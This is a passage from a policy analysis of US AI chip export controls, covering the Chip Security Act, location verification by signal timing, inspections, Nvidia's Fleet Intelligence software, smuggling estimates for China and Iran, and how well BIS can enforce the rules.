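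The definition would cover timed signals between the chip and a trusted server, but also periodic inventories at the buyer's site or regular statements by an American company that it still controls all its chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had already accepted these alternatives. Senator Warren, who supports the bill, said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", but a company could comply with Huizenga's text without any tag.

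The final rule could require companies to tell BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted location, or when they find signs of tampering. Commerce could also keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Within two years it would have to study stronger mechanisms, which it could then make mandatory.

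### The route through Congress

In August 2025, Huizenga filed an amendment to attach the bill to that year's defence bill, but the attempt failed (House Rules Committee, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and the vote was unanimous according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Supporters cited the Supermicro charges, then a few days old, as a reason to act, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

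Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for half a century. By July they expected a Senate amendment to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Senate version contained all three. The House had passed a version with no comparable provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

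On 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang's public hearing, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the three bills in the final package. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people who said this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders and that the bills had changed little. Leaders had not yet published the package's text, and both chambers still had to pass it. If the president signs it in late December 2026, the final rule will be due a year later.

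### How a chip can prove where it is

The method that has attracted most attention works without GPS. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rejects GPS as the main safeguard because the signals are easy to fake and may not reach the inside of a data centre. It proposes timing how long the chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
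2. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it. The signature proves which chip answered, and because the number is new, nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The landmark checks the signature and notes how much time has passed since it sent the number.
4. It calculates how far a signal could have travelled in that time.

No signal can outrun light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so:

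maximum distance = 300 km per millisecond × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Dubai, and the chip replies to a landmark there within 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres from the landmark, so it cannot be in Tehran, which is about 1,200 kilometres away. But it could still be in Bandar Abbas, or on Kish Island, where Iran planned one of its GPU farms.

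| Place to rule out | Distance from Dubai | The chip must reply in less than about |
|---|---|---|
| Tehran | about 1,200 km | 8 milliseconds |
| Bandar Abbas | about 240 km | 1.6 milliseconds |
| Kish Island | about 200 km | 1.3 milliseconds |

It is easier to show that a chip is not in China than that it is not in Iran. Hainan, an island in China's far south, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds is not in mainland China or on Hainan. Dubai is so close to Iran that a chip would have to answer a landmark there in about a tenth of that time to rule out Iran.

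### Why the real bounds are looser

Internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Cables also take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Suppose the chip is in Dubai, at the end of a 50-kilometre cable. The signal's round trip takes half a millisecond. If the equipment and the signature add two milliseconds, the answer reaches the landmark after 2.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 375 kilometres. That rules out Tehran but not Bandar Abbas or Kish.

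A slow reply therefore does not show that a chip has moved. Because congestion varies, the landmark can repeat the test many times and keep the fastest reply. It could also assume that signals travel at normal internet speeds, which would shrink the limit from 375 kilometres to 250, but physics would no longer guarantee that limit. IAPS warns that someone with an unusually fast private line could make a chip look nearer than it is.

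*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that using several landmarks narrows the area where a chip could be, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tests location claims against the area where these ranges overlap, since the chip cannot be outside it. In a trial with 169 public measuring stations, one station gave a physically impossible result because its registered location was wrong. The method discarded that result because it disagreed with the others, but a system with only a few landmarks would have fewer results to compare.

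Distant landmarks add little. A chip in Dubai is about 350 kilometres from Muscat, the capital of Oman. Even over a perfectly straight cable, its reply would show only that it was within about 525 kilometres of Muscat, and Bandar Abbas, in southern Iran, is closer than that. Ruling out southern Iran requires landmarks in the Emirates, preferably close to the data centres. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on the idea, says this may be prohibitive in places prone to smuggling, because the people running the landmarks must be trustworthy. IAPS puts the method's precision at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on how it is set up.

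The scheme also depends on the key staying secret, because a machine with a copy could answer in the chip's place. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers, for its article *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that Nvidia's key sits on the chip and is very hard to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident that a key is safe from adversaries who have physical access to the chip. They propose recognising each GPU by tiny differences in its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100 percent of chips.

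Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. That seems the right standard for smuggling, because a broker would find it harder to break into hundreds of chips without leaving a trace than to relabel boxes. But a government with a good laboratory might be able to break into the chips undetected.

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of location verification has worked on H100s. They estimate that developing the software on the chips would cost less than $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price in the case against Greg Lui, $12.5 million would buy about 44 H100 servers. The 2024 proposal's summary gave a lower figure of under $1 million to set up and run the system for several years. Estimates of the time needed have fallen from two to four years in *Mechanisms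 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) to about one year in Avellar and Grunewald's paper.

### Inspections, cameras and return requests

A chip in a shipping container cannot reply to a landmark, so timed replies would reveal diversion in transit only when the chip failed to come online. Avellar and Grunewald therefore describe other checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could put in place within about a year.

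| Method | How it works | Their rating | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | People can forge papers, and resales abroad are hard to follow |
| On-site inspection | Compare serial numbers and test the machines | High | Needs many staff, and a determined owner can stage it |
| Remote video | Watch through secure cameras at the data centre | Medium | The owner must install equipment, and AI can fake video |
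| Guided walkthrough | Direct an employee who carries a camera | Medium | Also open to fakery, so the auditor gives unexpected instructions |
| Random return | Ask the owner to send in a particular chip | High | Needs a register of chips, secure storage and trained staff |
| Customer checks | Search company records for hidden owners before the sale | Medium | Cannot detect diversion afterwards |
| Cloud audits | Check how much computing a provider rents to each customer | Medium | Auditors need access to the provider's business |

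The random return is the most unusual of these. BIS would pick a serial number from its register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check it and send it back. Data centres already pull chips out of servers when they fail, so pulling one for inspection is less disruptive than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

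A few requests can test a large fleet of chips. If a tenth of a company's chips were missing, twenty random requests would include at least one missing chip 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). If all the chips had gone to China, a single request would expose the company. But the owner could produce an imitation or a different chip with a copied serial number, so the staff receiving it would have to know how to recognize a substitute. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where the risk is high.

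Drawing on the Supermicro case, they suggest that inspectors confirm serial numbers with a cryptographic reply from a chip that is switched on, because labels can be forged. They also note that international nuclear inspectors, who concentrated on declared facilities, missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s. Chip inspections limited to the warehouses a buyer has named cannot find chips kept elsewhere.

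BIS could not carry out all this alone. The government has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that would still be too little. They propose checking every chip's location cheaply by timing its replies, and sending people only when something looks wrong. Private auditors approved by BIS would do much of the work, but no system for approving them exists yet.

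### Nvidia's own software

On 10 December 2025, two days after the Gatekeeper announcement, Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The software estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, as IAPS had proposed. Customers would install it voluntarily, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that smugglers would not install it.

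The product, Fleet Intelligence, went on general release in 2026 and is free. Its main commercial purpose is maintenance. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server reports power use, temperature, faults and other data to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can also have each GPU sign a set of measurements with its built-in key, once a day or on demand. The signature shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its low-level software. Nvidia's description covers how this establishes a chip's identity, but not how accurately the service can locate the chip.

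The signed check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the two newest generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H100 or H200 but cannot have it sign the measurements. Fleet Intelligence does not support the Ampere generation, which includes the A100 and A800. The signed check therefore covers none of the GPUs that agents seized in Operation Gatekeeper. TechRound reports that Nvidia told Reuters it was looking at options for the older chips.

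On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's closed testimony to House leaders, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. They would use the software to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. It covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, which is a small start, since Megaspeed alone may have bought about as many. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed what would happen to a company that refuses.

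The requirement is aimed at companies like Megaspeed. It might not have caught the alleged schemes of Hsu or Lui, whose customers did not claim to be cloud companies. A front company that says it is buying chips for its own use also appears to fall outside the requirement, unless the Chip Security Act requires such checks generally.

### Objections and replies

Chipmakers' main objection is lost sales. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and AMD, calls the mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman quotes the association and recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. He expects AI chip buyers to turn to China in the same way, and notes that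 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

The satellite precedent is a fair warning, but the Huawei figure is weak evidence for it. Huawei shipped those chips inside China, where the United States already bars sales of Nvidia's best products, so the figure does not show that a buyer in Brazil would give up Nvidia to avoid a location check. Nvidia's own software also makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible, though nobody has yet tested them on a large scale against people trying to cheat.

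Location checks might help sales. Huizenga's text asks Commerce to consider looser controls for countries where chips carry location checks. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, complained to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the November 2026 rules add another layer of compliance for honest customers. But he said that if promising to install Nvidia's tool would help win approval, "we're going to do it". Some tracking companies also support the bill, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, but they stand to gain business from it.

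The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could compromise the systems that the chips run. But experts consulted by Reuters thought location checks were possible without weakening a chip's security, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. The risk depends largely on the design. A chip that only signs a number exposes little to an attacker, while management software with a constant connection to an outside service exposes more. Nvidia has published its program's code so that customers can check what the program sends, and has made the program read-only so that it cannot change their settings.

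Foreign buyers may also fear that Washington could switch their chips off. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about hidden access, and Nvidia replies that its GPUs contain no kill switches or backdoors. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids such features. That overstates Huizenga's text, which provides only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require them. The text also leaves Commerce's other powers intact. The fear has some basis, since IAPS's discussion of location verification included "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. But the bill does not require this, and a landmark that times a chip's reply cannot turn the chip off.

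The privacy objection is stronger against the bill's record of users than against the timing method. Timing reveals roughly where a chip is, but nothing about the work it is doing. The record would list who holds every advanced chip abroad, and allied governments may not want Washington to have that information. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to be flexible where its rules conflict with local privacy or data-storage laws. Companies that use Fleet Intelligence also send Nvidia far more than location data, including how busy their chips are.

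Smugglers can keep a chip off the internet, since a GPU does not need a connection to train a model. The landmark then gets no reply. A missing reply can itself be a warning if BIS knows the chip exists and who is responsible for it. If Company-1's servers had been subject to such checks, 2,107 of them failing to reply for months would have looked suspicious long before anyone opened a warehouse. But a missing reply does not show where a chip has gone, and an honest owner may have disconnected it for security.

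The bill would also do little about chips that are already abroad. It applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip after the rule takes effect, so an H100 that reached Shenzhen in 2024 can stay there unnoticed. New software could in principle add location verification to older chips, but only if their owners install it.

### What the checks could do about Iran

Smuggling to Iran is harder to detect than smuggling to China because the quantities are small. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, ordinary faults at the rate of the American supercomputing centre would take about 450 out of service every year. A trader who sent a single eight-chip server to Tehran would add eight to that number. BIS could notice if all eight disappeared on the same day from the same owner, but it would have to ask why, and the owner could plausibly claim that the server had broken down.

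Random requests have a similar limit. If BIS asked for 1,000 chips a year out of a million abroad, the chance of choosing at least one of those eight would be under 1 percent. Meeting a deadline of one or two days would also prove less in Dubai than in Malaysia, because Dubai is so close to Bandar Abbas. BIS could improve the odds by concentrating on small dealers in the Emirates, but only if those dealers were in its register.

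Most of the hardware that Iran is known or likely to have would escape the checks. Huizenga's text excludes products that their makers do not design or market for AI data centres, such as the gaming cards in IranDoc's server and the Jetson modules found in drones. A second-hand A100 is a data-centre chip, but Fleet Intelligence does not support it, and a dealer willing to break the embargo would probably ignore a location rule too. Nvidia's location checks do not cover Chinese accelerators. Nor would location checks detect Iranians who use Claude or rent GPUs abroad, because those chips are where their owners declared them to be.

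The checks would be most useful for the large new chip fleets in the Emirates. BIS no longer reviews each order from the approved companies there, but it would regain some oversight if the chips regularly sent signed replies to landmarks beside their data centres. The chips are new enough for Nvidia's signed check and are in few buildings. Under Huizenga's text, however, the two approved Emirati companies might avoid timed checks if they become American to keep their approval. They could then offer to certify their own chips, if Commerce accepted that they had secure control of them.

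For smaller buyers, BIS would at least have a signed reply from the chip instead of a story like the one about "samples" that Bahram Ostovari allegedly had an employee tell the agency. No location scheme would cover the simple components in his case, but an officer could ask a recent AI server for a reply within a millisecond or two, and a chip in Tehran could not respond that quickly.

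## How much is smuggled and what the controls achieve

Few chips abroad are subject to mandatory location checks, so nobody can count how many have been diverted. Researchers instead estimate the number smuggled into China, using court cases, press investigations and the Chinese resale market. Their central estimates for 2024 and 2025 are in the hundreds of thousands of chips, with very wide ranges. No comparable estimate appears to exist for Iran.

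Smugglers handle several chip models, so most estimates are in H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's computing speed relative to an H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.3 and an A100 as about 0.3.

### From court cases to estimates

In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington thought China could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024. The most detailed later study is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Its list of known cases makes it possible to separate what smugglers have admitted from what others have alleged or inferred.

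| Basis | H100-equivalents sent to China by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hao Global's guilty plea | 1,776 |
| All criminal cases on Epoch AI's list | about 160,000 |
| Criminal cases and press reports together | about 282,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the true total | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The Supermicro case and Megaspeed make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000. The list includes all $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers, although prosecutors have quantified the diversion of only $510 million worth. For Megaspeed, Epoch AI subtracted the roughly 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia located from the 136,000 that Megaspeed reportedly imported. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in a warehouse or in a data centre that Nvidia did not visit. Greg Lui's case came too late for the list and would add about 8,500 H100s at his price.

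### Why the ranges are so wide

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts from the known cases and scales them up:

total smuggled = chips in known cases that really arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

Suppose that chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s, about half of the alleged number, actually arrived. If 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, the total is about 190,000. At 25 percent it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI assumed that 25 percent was the most likely share, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has measured the share for chips.

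The other estimate starts from sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. Reporters had found 70 to 100 such sellers in 2024. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 that year, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the two low figures gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 1.8 million. Values near the middle of each range, 75 sellers with about 1,570 chips each, give 118,000. Since some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumed that only about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises this middle estimate to about 144,000.

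In both cases, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of these totals gives the range. The table gives ranges that each group thinks have a 90 percent chance of containing the true number.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
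| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

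Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 H100s at Lui's price. Trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free zone, but a gap this large is consistent with the routes prosecutors describe.

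Searches for individual shipments have found much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth a total of $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, so a server declared as "computer parts" would have been missed.

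None of this can be repeated for Iran. The published smuggling cases include no AI accelerator bound for the country, so scaling them up would give an estimate of zero. That would be misleading, since Iranian officials say they have bought GPUs. No one has published a survey of Iranian sellers either.

### Denying all access

Whether the controls work depends on what they are supposed to do. The strictest aim is to keep all or nearly all restricted chips out of China. In 2023, CNAS thought smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is far above that.

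Chinese institutions can still buy small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips almost routinely. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 of them between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Most of the buyers had links to the government and the defence industry. Sixteen older chips were enough to train Chang Guang's satellite-image model, so purchases on this scale can matter for military research.

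The controls do stop very large legal sales. In November 2026 a House disclosure showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. They were for more computing power than Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in two years. At the price per chip in Alan Hsu's orders, the chips would have cost about $26 billion, so money was not what held these companies back.

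### Limiting the size of clusters

A thousand chips scattered among fifty universities cannot train a frontier model, so the controls could let many chips through and still prevent China from building the largest clusters. They seem to have prevented such clusters inside China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

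Huawei has not published these figures. Epoch AI estimated how much heat the site can shed, and thus how much electricity its chips can use, by counting and measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images. It checked this power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup generators. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales and the chips' efficiency. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the study, gives the result as about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

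Seven percent is still a lot of computing. If Ascend chips did as much useful work as H100s of the same rated speed, Horinger could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in two weeks. The Ascend chips probably do less, because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, but the largest American sites are growing too.

The comparison also leaves out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that these make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power but a third of what is usable for training the most advanced models, because foreign data centres connect them in larger clusters. It puts that third at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Most of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia. Until November 2026, then, the controls were better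 at keeping large clusters out of China than at stopping Chinese companies from using them.

The new remote-access rule is meant to close this gap. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 percent of rented computing that the rule stops delays China's frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by five to six months. The rule's effect depends heavily on how BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems. The operator of two of the three Johor sites gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, and ByteDance could say that it uses the chips to choose videos for TikTok.

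### Raising cost and delay

Epoch AI found that smuggled servers could sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. One order worth about $50 million reportedly sold for $103 million, though another sold for only 28 percent above the original price. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make computing about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies.

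Legal chips could cost even more per unit of computing power. Before the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, which Epoch AI equates to about 220,000 H100s. That is around $82,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times what Lenovo charged Hsu for an H100. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its large, fast memory makes it better at running models than its TPP suggests. But a company training a model needed several H20s to match one H100.

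Evidence of delay is more recent and less certain. Tencent's president has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could come more than a year apart, up from six months, if it lost all access to overseas computing. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu may not release GLM-5.5, originally planned for November, until early 2027 or later.

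The rule is very unlikely to have caused all of Zhipu's delay, since it took effect on 19 November and existing data centres have until February to get licences. Another possible cause, which Lin mentions, is that American companies have been blocking "distillation", in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Chinese companies also have an interest in blaming Washington for late products.

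### Keeping a lead

Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculates that 16 times the training computing should produce a lead of about 13 months, as Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China*. The institute thinks distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

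If this is right, chip controls alone cannot preserve the full lead, because Chinese developers can close part of it by distilling the models. Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology who testified to Congress in April 2026, cautioned that distillation does not fully explain China's progress. He credited Chinese developers with advances of their own, some of which they made because computing power was scarce.

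It is also hard to tell how much of the American advantage comes from the controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, against $102 billion for China's major companies. The United States would probably have more chips even if China could buy freely. But the $102 billion is partly a result of the controls, because Alibaba and ByteDance were not allowed to buy H200s.

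Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes China's progress partly to loopholes and distillation. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips, says the opposite. The rented clusters support Anthropic's claim about loopholes. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, who could only have rented or smuggled the chips.

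### Do efficient methods make controls futile?

In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made an early case against hardware controls. They examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model Tencent had just released, which matched or beat leading open models on several tests. Tencent reported training it on H20s, which were then legal in China. The training code was consistent with this, since it used a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's older chips lack, and a networking feature that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre GPUs.

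Tencent got good results from the weaker chips with methods that American developers also used. The model activates only some of its weights for each word fragment, which reduces the arithmetic needed. The 16-bit format takes half the memory of ordinary 32-bit numbers. The software also divides the weights and training records among many GPUs. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software was undoing the effect of performance thresholds. They predicted that Nvidia would keep designing chips just under each new limit and Chinese companies would keep using them.

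Three-quarters of the H100's performance is too high an estimate for the H20, whose TPP is only about 15 percent of the H100's. Tencent's achievement is therefore more impressive, but Tencent also needed many more chips than an American company would have.

Two months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said the training had cost about $6 million. Many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* replies that DeepSeek had ample resources. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had spent heavily on two data centres, and only four other Chinese companies owned as many chips at the time.

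Chinese companies' behaviour since then is better evidence of whether efficient methods can replace advanced chips. Buyers pay up to double for smuggled B200s and rent more than a million H100-equivalents abroad, which they would not do if those methods could replace the chips. American companies can also use the same methods on far more hardware. Gupta and colleagues were right that a threshold cannot keep a skilled team from training a strong model, but they did not show that the team would do as well as a rival with several times the computing power.

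### Do controls build up Huawei?

A second objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Hindustan Times reports that Huawei's share of China's AI chip sales roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, and that the bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the market in 2028, up from 40 percent. DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to its V4 model so that Huawei could adapt its chips to the model, and DeepSeek runs its service on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to a Tom's Hardware article reprinted by SoylentNews.

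Chinese companies are also trying to train models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

Huawei would still supply far less computing power than Nvidia, even with a large share of the Chinese market. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year would be equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

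Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. China makes little of it, so Huawei has relied partly on Korean memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. The controls on finished chips lead buyers to turn to Huawei, but the controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much it can produce.

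Even so, 880,000 H100-equivalents in one year is more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling through 2025. If Huawei solves its memory problem, catching smugglers will matter less. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that loosening the controls would be worse, because three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling them might not weaken Huawei much either, since Beijing has been holding back H200 imports to protect Chinese chipmakers.

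### What BIS has to enforce the rules

Critics also point out that very few people enforce the controls. BIS had $87 million for export enforcement in fiscal 2025, according to Peters (2026), the Commerce official in charge of that work, and the money had to cover every kind of controlled export. It would buy about 310 H100 servers at Lui's price. Peters told Congress that his resources were "spread thin" and that violators took advantage of this. His office brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution the same year, more than three times its budget.

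BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* adds that one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, and that BIS relied on computer systems from 2006 and 2008. The agency's budget was $235 million in fiscal 2026. It wants $450 million for 2027, which would pay for 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

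The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) calls end-use checks a critical element of the agency's work. There appears to be no public count of the checks it makes on AI chips. If each of the 12 officers made two visits a week for 48 weeks, they would make about 1,150 a year, and those visits would have to cover machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods as well as chips.

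More visits would help only if BIS chose and recorded them better. The Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the agency picks risky shipments to check, documents the results, and follows up violations. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in 2025 that BIS's funding had roughly doubled since 2013 but that it had no long-term workforce plan. Much of the recent increase went to controls on Russia and to a new office for the security of communications technology.

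Peters also wants higher fines. The current maximum is twice the value of the sale. If a company had a one in four chance of paying it, the expected cost would be half the value of the sale, which reselling at 1.5 times the original price would just cover. The real chance is probably lower, because not every scheme that comes to light ends in a maximum fine. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people whom American courts can reach.

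Thin enforcement explains why so many chips get through. It is a weaker argument for dropping the controls, because BIS has never had enough staff to show what full enforcement would achieve. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be useful even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

### The four aims applied to Iran

Iran has far less AI hardware than China, but chip controls explain only a small part of the difference, because Iranian buyers already could not legally buy data-centre GPUs from American sellers before the controls began in October 2022.

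| Aim | Position in Iran | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Deny all access | State bodies have GPUs, mostly of unknown models | Neither the embargo nor the chip rules achieved this |
| Limit clusters | The national platform's reported speed equals at most about 150 H100s | Small budgets, then the embargo |
| Raise cost and delay | Buyers reportedly pay triple the world price, and the platform missed its deadlines | The embargo for the price, war for much of the delay |
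| Keep a lead | No frontier model, but free use of downloaded ones | Poverty and isolation |

The effect of each of these causes on cluster size can be roughly estimated. With its whole 2025 budget, Hossein Afshin's office could have bought about 1,100 H100s in servers at the normal price, or fewer than 400 at the tripled price. Even if Nvidia had been free to sell to it, the office could have afforded a cluster little more than 1 percent of Horinger's present size. If the reported price is right, the embargo accounts for the drop from 1,100 to 400. The gap between 400 and the platform's 150 or fewer may come from scarcity, other spending, or errors in the reported speed.

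This "poverty" is partly a choice about what to spend money on, since the defence ministry's imports show that the state could have afforded a much larger cluster. Sanctions have also contributed to it by cutting Iran's oil income and weakening its currency. Russia, with more money and more trading partners, obtained far more hardware under similar chip rules.

The newer chip controls probably had their main direct effect in the Emirates, where the 2023 licence requirement must have reduced the number of H100s that Iranian buyers could easily get, though nobody has measured by how much.

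War did more visible damage than export controls. The airstrike on Sharif University took more AI hardware from Iran than any seizure on public record, and the June 2025 war had probably already delayed the national platform.

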